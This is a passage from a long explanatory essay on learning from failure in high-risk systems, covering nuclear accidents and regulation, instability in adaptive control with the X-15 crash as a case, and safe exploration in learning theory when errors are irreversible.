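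The missing lesson was one page of instructions, held by people at a different company from those who needed it. Afterwards the NRC set up an office to analyse operating data and required better simulators. It also required emergency procedures that start from symptoms, such as pressure and temperature, so that operators can act before they know which part has failed. These changes address Perrow's argument better than a new valve would have, because they help with combinations of faults that nobody has listed.

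### Ignalina and Chernobyl

Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing them into a reactor normally slows the chain reaction. In the Soviet RBMK reactor, the rods had graphite sections below the absorbing part. When a rod started down from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction there sped up for the first few seconds.

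Physicists measured this effect in 1983 while starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to INSAG-7, a 1992 report by the IAEA's safety advisers, the chief designer told other RBMK plants about it and proposed changes, but nobody made them before the accident. The experts involved thought the effect would matter only if nearly all the rods were withdrawn and power was concentrated low in the core, and that this would not happen. Operating instructions limited how far the rods could be withdrawn, but the operators did not know that breaking the limit could make an emergency shutdown dangerous.

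On 26 April 1986, during a delayed electrical test at Chernobyl, the staff were running Unit 4 at low power with nearly all its control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the shutdown button, power surged and destroyed the reactor. INSAG-7 found that the rods probably contributed to the surge, along with the reactor's tendency to speed up as its cooling water boiled. In August 1986, Soviet officials had mainly blamed the operators. The IAEA's advisers accepted much of that account and changed their emphasis only when Soviet scientists released more information.

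Secrecy was only part of the problem, since the designers and the plants had at least some of the facts. They had judged a dangerous state to be improbable and relied on operators to avoid it without telling them why. After 1986 Soviet engineers rebuilt the control rods, added fixed absorbers, used more highly enriched fuel and made emergency shutdown faster. Nuclear utilities around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in 1989 to do internationally what INPO was doing in the United States.

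### Fukushima

The tsunami of 11 March 2011 flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant to a depth of several metres. It submerged the seawater pumps, most of the backup generators and much of the electrical switchgear, and three cores melted. The design tsunami was about 3 metres when the plant was first licensed, and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had later raised the estimate to about 6 metres.

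In 2002 a Japanese government panel concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the offshore trench. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that such an earthquake could send water as high as 15.7 metres at the site. Managers asked an engineering society to study the method and added no protection in the meantime. TEPCO told the regulator about the figure on 7 March 2011.

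In *Reframing of Nuclear Safety Logic on the Basis of Resilience Engineering*, the nuclear engineer Kitamura doubts that the experts simply believed their own claims of safety. Officials and former managers told an independent investigation that they had known the precautions were inadequate but thought speaking up would change nothing. Directors also faced pressure to cut costs. Kitamura thinks a deeper cause was the assumption that once a plant reaches a certain standard, good maintenance will keep it safe. Japanese experts had once described seven levels of defence, from the choice of site to emergency planning, but the regulations in practice covered three. His account of the causes is more persuasive than his remedy, resilience engineering, which the article does not test.

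Seismologists disagreed about the warning, so it looks clearer in hindsight than it was. In 2022 a Tokyo court held former TEPCO executives liable for ignoring it, and in 2025 a higher court overturned the judgment. But the cheaper precautions made sense even while seismologists disagreed. If the chance of such a wave was even 1 in 1,000 per year, it was about 3 per cent over 30 years, which is enough to justify watertight doors and a generator on higher ground. The owner of the Tokai plant, further south, had raised a wall around its seawater pumps after local officials published a new tsunami estimate. The work was unfinished in March 2011, but it saved enough pumps to keep two of the plant's three backup generators running.

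Before the accident, Japanese law gave regulators no clear power to impose new standards on existing plants. A new regulator received that power in 2012, and most of the country's reactors stayed shut for years while owners tried to comply. Also in 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators that could cool the core after any event that disabled the installed ones. This equipment is close to Wildavsky's idea of general reserves, since a portable pump is useful whatever disabled the installed one. The NRC justified the order as necessary for adequate protection, so it did not need to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. NRC staff also recommended filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors. The calculated benefits did not cover the cost, and the commissioners declined to require them.

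### Has the record improved?

Core melts are too rare to show whether the industry has learned, so researchers have studied more frequent problems. In *Learning by Accident?* (1996), Paul David, Roland Maude-Griffin and Geoffrey Rothwell analysed how long American reactors ran between unplanned outages and found that the risk of an outage fell after Three Mile Island. Emergency shutdowns also fell, from roughly seven a year per American reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the 2000s.

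These figures are good evidence that plants became better run, but weaker evidence that disasters became less likely. An outage costs a company money every day, so owners had a reason to prevent outages whether or not they cared about safety. All American plants went through the aftermath of Three Mile Island together, so there is no comparison group. Fewer outages also need not mean fewer core melts, since a plant can keep running while a dangerous fault develops, as Davis-Besse did while acid corroded its reactor's lid.

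Estimates of the core-melt rate depend on what one counts. By March 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, and the best-known accidents were Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The table shows how surprising three accidents would be at different underlying rates.

| Chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Accidents expected | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
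| 1 in 5,000 | 2.9 | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.45 | 18 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.145 | about 1 in 2,200 |

The record is therefore compatible with the common target of 1 in 10,000, but not with claims that the whole fleet was ten times safer than that. Some critics count each melted reactor at Fukushima separately, which brings the total to five. The 18 per cent in the middle row would then be replaced by the chance of five or more, which is under 2 per cent. But this calculation assumes that accidents are independent, and a single tsunami flooded all three reactors. Defenders of Western plants would leave out Chernobyl because of its design, while others would add partial meltdowns at early reactors such as Fermi.

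Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque (2014) gave more weight to recent events and estimated that Fukushima should raise the expected risk of a core melt in the following year about tenfold. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette (2017) used a broader list, counting any event that cost at least $20 million. They found that such events became rarer after Chernobyl, but that the worst losses grew more extreme relative to the rest after Three Mile Island. This pattern resembles Wildavsky's prediction that heavy prevention would make trouble less frequent but more catastrophic. However, it rests on very few large accidents, and the list can include costly breakdowns that released no radiation.

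### One design, many reactors

France bought nearly all its reactors in a few standard series, and one company, EDF, runs them. A lesson from one reactor usually applies directly to the others in its series. By the rule of three, it takes 3,000 reactor-years without a failure to support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the yearly failure rate. A fleet of 56 identical reactors would accumulate them in about 54 years. If the fleet were split evenly among seven designs, each design would need 375 years.

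Reactors that share a design also share its faults. In late 2021 EDF found that corrosion had cracked stressed steel in the emergency-cooling pipes of a reactor at Civaux. It shut down the three other reactors of that series as a precaution, then found similar cracks in a reactor of another series at Penly. By the summer of 2022 a dozen reactors were out of service for checks or repairs. These outages, together with maintenance delayed by the pandemic, cut EDF's nuclear output in France from 361 terawatt-hours in 2021 to 279 in 2022. That year France imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in over four decades.

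Standardisation also helped with the repair. EDF traced most of the cracking to the layout of the pipes, in which layers of hot and cooler water strained the metal, and could predict which series were most at risk. It then applied the same inspection method and replacement pipes at one site after another. But in early 2023 inspectors at Penly reported a crack 23 millimetres deep in a pipe wall 27 millimetres thick, on a line that EDF had not considered especially vulnerable. The crack was at a weld that workers had repaired during construction, so the reactor differed from others of the same design more than its drawings suggested.

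With several designs, a country is less likely to lose all its reactors at once, but it learns more slowly about each design. Suppose every design has an independent 10 per cent chance of a fault that shuts down all the reactors built to it. On average, 5.6 of the 56 reactors would shut down whether the country used one design or seven, but the chance of losing all 56 would fall from 10 per cent with one design to 1 in 10 million with seven. A country that depends on its reactors for most of its electricity might therefore reasonably choose at least two designs, even if it gains less experience with each.

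### A return to building and testing

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders to speed up nuclear power. EO 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. EO 14301 directed the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside the national laboratories, with the goal of each reaching criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026. The developers pay for their own reactors and do not need an NRC licence for the tests.

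The Department of Energy (2026) announced that four reactors, from Antares, Valar Atomics, Deployable Energy and Aalo Atomics, had gone critical by the deadline. This beat the target number, but Antares and Aalo ran their tests at the Idaho National Laboratory, so at most two of the four were outside the laboratories. Patel (2026) reported in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality* that Oklo's reactor in Texas became the fifth in August. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) counted seven by late November, adding two experiments at a federal site in Nevada.

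Most of these were tests at almost zero power. New Atlas' *Modular next-gen US nuclear reactor goes critical* explains that such a test checks the physics models, the shape of the core and the control rods without producing much heat. This can be valuable, as start-up physics tests at Ignalina revealed the fault in the RBMK's rods. But a reactor that has barely run contains few fission products and needs almost no cooling after shutdown, so a zero-power test provides very little information about the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. POWER Magazine's *Valar Atomic’s Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* quotes Valar itself as saying that "power operations prove the engineering".

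Those operations are starting more slowly. Valar said in June that it had begun raising power. According to Freedom Bunker, Antares plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027. If ten such reactors each ran for six months without a serious failure, they would total five reactor-years. That would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6 per reactor-year, and only if one treats ten different designs as the same machine.

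A better argument for testing is that it replaces assumptions with measurements. An experiment with molten chloride fuel, due to go critical as early as 2027, should provide data that have so far come "from models alone", according to an Idaho laboratory director quoted in Southern Company's *U.S. Department of Energy Funding Accelerates World-First Molten Chloride Reactor Experiment* (2026). In an earlier test, on 3 April 1986, engineers at Idaho's experimental reactor EBR-II turned off the main coolant pumps at full power and prevented the emergency shutdown. The test showed that as the reactor heated up, its fuel and structure expanded and the chain reaction died down by itself, without damage.

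Small, remote test reactors also come close to meeting Morone and Woodhouse's conditions for trial and error, since fewer people are at risk and results come quickly. Even so, in January 1961 a worker at SL-1, a small army reactor in Idaho, pulled the central control rod too far out by hand, causing a power surge that killed all three people there. Designers afterwards made it a rule that no single rod should be able to start a reactor. This was a useful lesson, but an engineer could have reached it beforehand by calculation.

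From 25 November 2026, a final NRC rule allows applicants for commercial plant licences to use evidence from reactors that the Department of Energy or the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, has authorised. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* notes that applicants must still identify differences in design, site or hazards between the test reactor and the commercial one. The size of these differences varies. Last Energy is building its pilot with the full-scale core of its commercial reactor, whereas Westinghouse tested a one-fifth-scale model.

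Supporters consider the old process slow and expensive. The NRC took almost 42 months to review one NuScale design, and its chairman now wants to review a new type of reactor in about 18 months. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, fear the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently. There is some precedent for the critics' concern. Congress created the NRC in 1974 because the old Atomic Energy Commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and the Department of Energy now does both for its pilot reactors.

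Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026, also affects how firmly designs stay fixed. Calculated accident probabilities are central to it, whereas they mostly play a supporting part in the older routes (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). This suits unfamiliar designs for which the detailed older rules make little sense, but those designs also have the least operating data for the calculations.

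In July 2026 the NRC proposed amending 10 CFR 50.59. Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, owners could use calculated risks to show that a change raises the likelihood of an accident no more than minimally. They could also switch to new methods of safety analysis without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models. The proposal would also set thresholds for design changes that the NRC demands at some plants. The NRC estimates that the whole package would save it and the industry $1.86 billion before discounting. Numerical limits could make decisions more consistent and spare reviewers some trivial cases. But an owner could change both the plant and the method used to judge the change, and the calculated risk would not include any hazard missing from the model.

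Public challenges to licences will also move faster. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* describes strict deadlines for contested hearings, which apply to cases the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. The NRC dropped a plan to limit representation by non-lawyers, so local groups can still argue their own cases, though with less time to prepare.

Faster reviews require experienced reviewers, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop reports that commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the most senior staff were leaving and would "be replaced by interns and fellows". The White House's proposed 2027 budget would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts. New reactors will produce many reports of minor faults in their first years, as the Davis-Besse plant did in 1977, and NRC staff will have to recognise which ones matter.

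## Why a controller that adapts can become unstable

American nuclear rules require a plant's owner to review a change before making it. An adaptive controller changes its own settings while running, sometimes many times a second, and nobody reviews each change. Whoever approves such a controller is therefore approving every setting it might reach. Control theorists have been studying when adaptive control is safe since the 1950s, and two short equations can show how it becomes unstable.

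### Fixed, robust and adaptive control

Take a process that follows the equation

x′ = ax + u.

Here x is the distance from the target, x′ is the rate at which that distance changes, and u is the controller's action. If a is positive, the process moves away from its target unless something pushes it back, like a broom balanced upright on a hand. With a = 1 and no control, x grows from 1 to 2.7 after one second and 7.4 after two.

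The simplest controller pushes back in proportion to the error, so that u = −kx. Engineers call k the gain. The equation becomes x′ = (a − k)x, and the error shrinks whenever k is greater than a.

In fixed-gain control, the designer chooses k in advance. Robust control usually keeps the gain fixed too, but the designer chooses it to work across a range of possible processes. For example, if a might be anything from 0 to 3, a gain of 5 is enough in every case. An adaptive controller adjusts k during operation in response to the error.

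A very high fixed gain does not solve the problem, because real actuators take time to respond and strong corrections that arrive late overshoot. If a process needs a gain above 1 but becomes unstable above 16, a designer can choose a value in between. But if the actuators might lose 95 per cent of their strength, the gain would have to be above 20 after the loss, and no single value would work in both conditions.

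As an aircraft climbs out of the atmosphere, the air thins and its control surfaces lose their effect. Designers can store a table of gains for different speeds and altitudes, but they then need accurate measurements and a good model of the aircraft. An adaptive controller is meant to work with less of this information.

### A controller that learns from its error

One simple learning rule is

k′ = gx²,

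where g sets the speed of learning. The gain rises as long as there is any error, and it rises fastest when the error is large. Let a and g both be 1, and start with x at 1 and k at 0.

At first k is too small and the error grows. After about 0.6 seconds, k reaches 1 and x peaks at 1.41. The error then shrinks, reaching 0.1 at about 3 seconds, and approaches zero while k settles near 2.41. The controller has learned from its error without being given the value of a, but the error had to grow by 41 per cent first.

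Theorists show that this works from any starting point by using a method that the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. A marble rolling in a bowl keeps losing energy to friction, so it can never climb higher than its starting energy allows, whatever path it takes. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that, like the marble's energy, is positive everywhere except at the resting point and never increases as the system moves. If engineers find such a function, they can prove stability without solving the system's equations.

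The squared error alone won't do, because x rises before it falls. A function that also includes the gain is

V = x² + (k − 2)².

Its rate of change is

V′ = 2x·x′ + 2(k − 2)·k′ = 2(1 − k)x² + 2(k − 2)x² = −2x².

The terms containing k cancel, so V falls whenever there is an error. It starts at 5, drops to 3 by the time x peaks, and ends near 0.17. Since V never exceeds its starting value, neither x nor k can grow without bound. The 2 in the formula could be any number greater than a, so the proof requires only that some adequate gain exists.

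In 1958 engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed adjusting each parameter in whichever direction reduced the squared error. This "MIT rule" could become unstable, especially when there was a delay between measuring an error and adjusting the parameter. Annaswamy and Fradkov remark that, in hindsight, the rule used only part of a Lyapunov function, since it included the error in performance but not the error in the parameters. From the 1960s onwards, theorists derived learning rules from Lyapunov functions so that the terms that could make the function increase would cancel.

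### How the gain drifts

A constant disturbance of 1, such as a steady wind, changes the equation to x′ = (1 − k)x + 1. With a fixed gain of 5, the error settles at 1/(5 − 1), or 0.25.

The adaptive controller keeps raising its gain. Any gain leaves an error of about 1/(k − 1), and the learning rule responds to every error in the same way, even though no gain can remove this one completely. The gain therefore rises at a rate of about 1/(k − 1)², which gives

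k − 1 ≈ (3t)^(1/3).

The growth keeps slowing but never stops. Engineers call this parameter drift. The proof no longer rules it out, because V′ is now −2x² + 2x, which is positive whenever x is between 0 and 1. V can therefore rise when the error is small and the controller seems to be working well.

In the equations so far, drift does no harm, because every gain above 1 is stable. But suppose the controller acts through two actuator stages in a row, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds, which the designer left out of the model as too quick to matter. The motion of the whole loop then depends on the roots of

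0.01s³ + 0.19s² + 0.8s + (k − 1) = 0.

Under a standard test, the loop is stable if k is above 1 and the product of the two middle coefficients is greater than the product of the outer two. The second condition is 0.152 > 0.01(k − 1), so k must be below 16.2.

| Approximate time | Gain k | Lasting error | How far k could still rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 | 0.25 | 3.2 times |
| 4 minutes | 10 | 0.11 | 1.6 times |
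| 15 minutes | 15 | 0.07 | 1.08 times |
| 1,170 seconds (19.5 minutes) | 16.2 | 0.066 | not at all |

Performance keeps improving until the gain reaches the limit. Beyond it, x begins to swing back and forth about every 0.7 seconds. The swings grow slowly at first: a ripple of 0.001 would take about two minutes to become as large as the lasting error. Larger swings then raise the gain faster, which makes the swings worse, and the learning rule cannot lower the gain again.

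A short test could easily miss this. The time to failure depends on the square of the disturbance, so a disturbance of 0.1 would take about 32 hours to push the gain to the limit, and a one-hour test would show a controller working well. The only warning would be the rise in k, which testers would miss if they recorded only x.

Controllers normally handle a steady push with an integral term, which keeps increasing the correction until the error is gone. That would work for this disturbance, but fast sensor noise can also raise the gain, because its square is always positive. Noise with a typical size of 0.05 would raise the gain from 2.4 to 16.2 in about an hour and a half.

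### The Rohrs counterexample

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that leading adaptive controllers of the time could fail in this way despite their stability proofs. The process in their best-known simulation was stable by itself, but it had fast dynamics that the designer's model left out. A command signal at certain frequencies, or a small persistent disturbance, could drive the gain up until it set off those dynamics. The loop became unstable once the feedback gain passed about 17, close to the limit in the example above.

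The proofs were correct, but they assumed a process with no disturbances and no dynamics missing from the model. Real processes have both. Littlewood and Strigini objected to relying on proofs about software for the same reason.

Annaswamy and Fradkov divide the replies into two groups. Some researchers kept the learning rules but required command signals that vary enough to keep the parameters from drifting. Others changed the rules, and three of their changes work in the example above.

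A dead zone switches learning off while the error is small. Leakage makes the gain decay slowly unless errors keep renewing it, as in the rule k′ = x² − 0.01k. A cap stops the gain from rising past a set value.

| Controller, with a disturbance of 1 | Where k settles | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed gain | 5 | 0.25 |
| Learning with a dead zone below 0.2 | about 6 | 0.20 |
| Learning with leakage of 0.01 | about 5.3 | 0.23 |
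| Learning with a cap of 10 | 10 | 0.11 |
| Learning with no change to the rule | never | shrinks to 0.066, then oscillation |

A dead zone leaves small errors uncorrected, and the designer has to know roughly how large the disturbances will be. With a steady disturbance of 4, the error would stay outside this dead zone until the gain reached 21, and the loop would become unstable before the gain got that high.

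If the disturbance stops, leakage reduces the gain the controller has learned. After nearly three minutes the gain falls below 1 and the process is unstable again. If vibration has kept x at about 0.001, the error then climbs to about 0.3 before the gain recovers, which is larger than the error the disturbance caused. Even after the system settles, an error of 0.1 remains, because only a continuing error can replace the gain that leaks away.

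To set a cap, the designer must know the maximum safe gain, and therefore something about the lags that the model left out. A cap also limits how far the controller can adapt. If the actuators lost 95 per cent of their strength, the process would need a gain above 20, which a controller capped at 10 could not supply.

The cap has the most general proof of the three here. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) showed that a soft cap, which slows learning as the gain nears its maximum, keeps all signals bounded for any command signal, in a class of systems that includes the Rohrs example. Most earlier replies were qualitative or held only near particular conditions. The proof mainly requires that the loop be stable with the gain held at the cap, for every value of a that the designer considers possible. A large error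 then drives the gain quickly to the cap, where the loop behaves almost like a stable fixed-gain controller, and the error shrinks again. The theorem guarantees only that the error stays bounded, and that bound may be too large for a particular aircraft or plant.

All three modifications require some of the advance knowledge that adaptation was supposed to make unnecessary. In this example, a fixed gain of 5 does about as well as the dead zone or leakage and is much simpler. Adaptation is worth the added complexity only if the process may change a lot. If the actuators lost 80 per cent of their strength, a fixed gain of 5 would act like a gain of 1, and a steady disturbance would make x diverge. All three modified controllers would remain stable.

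### Learning only from disturbance

The adaptive controller settled at a gain of 2.41, which worked, but it did not learn the value of a, which was 1. If it had started with an error of 3, it would have settled at about 4.16.

Learning the actual parameters requires signals that keep moving. Engineers call this condition persistent excitation. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning*, give the standard definition. If φ is the list of signals that multiply the unknown parameters, there must be a window length T and positive numbers c₁ and c₂ such that

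c₁I ≤ ∫ φφᵀ dτ ≤ c₂I

over every window of length T, where I is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, this means that the squared signal must add up to at least some fixed amount in every window. In the undisturbed example the signal is x, which dies away, so the condition fails.

Learning several parameters requires signals that are strong and vary independently. Cao and colleagues give the example of the signals sin t and −sin t, for which the measurement depends only on the difference between the two parameters. If the true values are 5 and 3, the data fit 12 and 10 equally well, however long the engineer waits. Their method finds which combinations of parameters can be determined from the data and learns only those.

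Persistent excitation guarantees that an adaptive controller can learn its parameters, though learning sometimes succeeds without it. The condition is awkward to meet in a dangerous process because it requires signals that keep varying, while operators want to keep the process steady.

A controller can lose what it has learned during a long period of quiet operation. Noise shifts its parameters, and nothing corrects them until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation is strong enough for the controller to learn better parameters, and the loop settles down again. Engineers call this bursting, and leakage does not necessarily prevent it. An occasional burst in an office heating system might cause an uncomfortable afternoon, but the first burst in an aircraft could destroy the system before the controller had learned anything useful.

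Feldbaum's dual control combines steering with probing, which means making small test movements to gain information. Annaswamy and Fradkov report his warning that too much probing can also make control unsatisfactory.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the gain in the example stays at 5, there is no disturbance, and we add a known test push to estimate a. The sensor may be wrong by up to 0.02 in either direction. A push of 0.1 moves x by only 0.025, so the reading is consistent with any a between −15 and 2.8. A push of 1 narrows the range to between 0.65 and 1.3 but moves the process ten times as far from its target.

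An ideal dual controller would weigh the harm of each test movement against all the ways the resulting information might improve its later control. This requires planning over everything the controller might learn, which is rarely practical to compute. Machine-learning researchers call a similar problem the exploration-exploitation trade-off.

### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it reached up to 354,200 feet and 6.7 times the speed of sound. Two of the three aircraft had conventional stability systems with fixed gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller.

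NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains how the controller worked. It compared the aircraft's rate of turn with the rate that a simple model gave for the pilot's command, multiplied the difference by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. It kept raising the gain until the system began to oscillate slightly, on the edge of instability. A device called the gain changer measured the oscillation and lowered the gain if the oscillation became too large. The oscillation was a continuous probe, in Feldbaum's sense, that showed how close the system was to instability without any measurement of the air.

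Pilots liked the system, particularly outside the atmosphere and during reentry. It damped out swings before thicker air could make them dangerous, and it freed the pilot to check other instruments. In denser air, pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain aircraft.

Adaptation also hid faults. Over 65 flights the system had two lasting failures that affected its performance, and the pilot noticed only one. Maintenance technicians found eight more failed components on the ground. The system also cancelled the small changes in balance that pilots were used to feeling when they lowered the landing gear. The pilots generally appreciated this, but were somewhat uncomfortable without the familiar cues.

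The gain was often wrong. Electrical noise and sharp pilot commands could resemble the oscillation, and the gain changer then lowered the gain when the aircraft needed more control. Slack in the mechanical linkages could hide the oscillation, so the gain drifted too high until a larger movement took up the slack and the controls shook.

The worst problem involved saturation, which occurs when a component reaches its limit. The tail surfaces could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. Large, slow signals could also saturate the electronics and mask the small oscillation that the gain changer relied on. The gain changer would then keep raising the gain even though the loop was already unstable. The oscillation grew until the surfaces were moving at their maximum speed, and then became a limit cycle, an oscillation that sustains itself.

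The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, so saturation in pitch could leave the pilot with no control in roll. This happened briefly on two flights. These near misses showed part of what would happen on the last flight. But Jeb Orr, an engineer who worked on NASA's later review of the accident, says people regarded the limit cycle as harmless when they considered the control system by itself.

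### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on its 65th flight. The aircraft had flown 64 times without being lost, which was enough to rule out only loss rates above about 1 in 21. Adams was to climb to about 250,000 feet and carry out several experiments. One experiment used a moving probe in the right wingtip pod, driven by an ordinary commercial motor that had worked on flights at lower altitudes. Nobody had tested the motor in the thin air of a high flight, because managers did not require such tests for equipment they considered inessential to flying.

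*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs what happened second by second. The B-52 released Adams at 10:30:07. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, electrical arcing began in the probe's motor and disturbed the electrical system of Adams's aircraft for almost three minutes. Data reaching the ground became erratic, and cockpit lights warned that the flight-data computer and the instruments were malfunctioning. By this account, Adams had no reliable control while the disturbance lasted.

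He carried on with the planned experiments. At 10:31:40 he began rocking the wings and banked further than he was supposed to, and the nose started to drift slowly to the right. He had switched his main attitude indicator to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally, and the instrument did not show which mode it was in. At 10:33:05 he took manual control of the small rockets that turn the aircraft where the air is too thin for its tail to work. His movements after that suggest he was reading the instrument as if it were in normal mode, and he did not correct the drift.

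On the ground, the controllers' radar disagreed with the aircraft's data, and one controller reported that Adams seemed to have a control problem. Even so, the messages he received were reassuring. At 10:32:43 the flight controller told him he was "right on the heading", and at 10:33:25 that he was a little high but in "real good shape". At 10:34:01 Adams said he was in a spin. The reply two seconds later was about putting away his experiment and turning on a camera.

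After three turns the aircraft came out of the spin, upside down and in a steep dive. Seven seconds later, at 10:34:37, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle and drove the tail surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate. Engineers knew that the controller tended to do this near maximum gain. Adams could not pull out of the dive. The aircraft began to break up at 10:34:54, and he was killed.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace until then to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

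### Could a better controller have saved the aircraft?

More than forty years after the crash, some control engineers still saw it mainly as a failure of early adaptive control. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested this view in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program* with a computer model of the aircraft and the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80 per cent loss of one tail surface's effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path, spun and went into a limit cycle.

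Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern design that combined a table of ordinary gains for ten points along the flight with an adaptive part. The adaptive part accounted for the actuators' limits and bounded its parameters, much like the cap described above. With the same fault, this controller completed the flight. They concluded that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely with such a controller.

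The simulation makes it plausible that the new controller handles a damaged tail surface much better, but it doesn't support the conclusion about the accident. The simulated fault was a steady loss of control strength, which the new controller was built to handle, while the real fault also disturbed the flight computer and the instruments. A simple automatic loop that followed the planned path replaced the pilot, so the simulation excluded the possibility of a pilot misreading a display. The model also failed to reproduce the excessive wing-rocking and the recovery from the spin. The new controller had more measurements and well-designed ordinary gains, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from adaptation.

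NASA's reviewers Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) gave a broader explanation in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. They found that the electrical, control and instrument failures affected Adams's decisions as well as the aircraft's motion. They also list several points at which someone could probably have prevented the loss. Ground control could have ended the mission when the warnings appeared. Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took manual control, but under an extremely heavy workload, he apparently forgot. If he had switched it off, the limit cycle would probably not have occurred.

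The two accounts agree that the limit cycle prevented recovery from the dive. But the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, well before the limit cycle began, so a better controller would also have had to deal with that earlier loss of control.

The accident board had also suspected that Adams was prone to vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended medical screening of future pilots and a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected his flying during the climb or the experiments. The display seems better justified, because it would have helped controllers see that the nose was off course, whatever the reason.

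Engineers could discover the limit cycle without a crash. Orr's team explained it with describing functions, an early-twentieth-century method for predicting when a control system with slack or limits will oscillate. Orr adds that designers who rely only on simulation today might miss it, because they see only the cases they think to run. NASA has since tried adaptation again, adding it to the fixed-gain controller for its Space Launch System rocket.

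## Learning when some errors cannot be undone

An adaptive controller can learn from a burst of instability only if the machine survives it. Learning theorists have studied the general problem of learning by trial and error when an error may be fatal. They have proved that very little can be guaranteed for a learner working alone. More can be guaranteed if the learner can ask someone for help, but only under strong assumptions.

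### Regret and recovery

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the learner is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a next state, whose probability depends only on the current state and the action. A delivery robot's state might be its position and battery level, and its reward might be one point per parcel. The robot starts without these probabilities, so it has to explore, which means trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict.

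Regret is how much less total reward a learner earns than a reference policy, often the best one possible. If a robot delivers 900 parcels when the best policy would have delivered 1,000, its regret is 100. Theorists usually want total regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average regret per step tends to zero. For example, if regret equals the square root of T, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average per step falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

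Most guarantees of this kind assume that the learner can recover from every error. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes several versions of this assumption. In one, someone returns the robot to its starting point after each attempt. In another, the robot can reach every state from every other. Some theorists instead compare the learner only with the best it could do from its present position. A robot that has fallen down a lift shaft can therefore meet their standard by doing as well as possible from the bottom.

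These assumptions suit games and simulators, where losing a game wastes only time. Ordinary feedback control also depends on errors being recoverable.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose a learner must choose between two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives 1 point per step forever, and the other to a state that gives no points forever. Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Nothing distinguishes the actions beforehand, so the learner can only guess. Its expected regret is about 500 over 1,000 steps and about 500,000 over a million, and the expected average per step never falls below one half.

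A cleverer algorithm does not help, because any rule that picks the right action in one world will pick the wrong one in a world where the two outcomes are swapped. A safe third action worth half a point per step would keep the learner out of Hell, but it would still score half a point less per step than in Heaven. To do better, the learner needs information from a source other than its own trials.

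### How long an explorer survives

Suppose a learner explores on 1 per cent of its steps, choosing at random among ten actions, one of which is always fatal. If it never takes the fatal action at other times, its chance of dying on each step is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001. Its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37, and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 0.00005.

An obvious remedy is to explore less as time goes on.

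| Chance of exploring at step t | Survives 1,000 steps | Survives 10,000 steps | Average explorations planned in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 100 |
| 1/t | 0.47 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 1/t² | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1.6 |

With an exploration rate of 1/t, the chance of survival still falls towards zero, but very slowly. With a rate of 1/t², the learner has an 84 per cent chance of surviving forever, but it explores so rarely that it will never try most of the ten actions.

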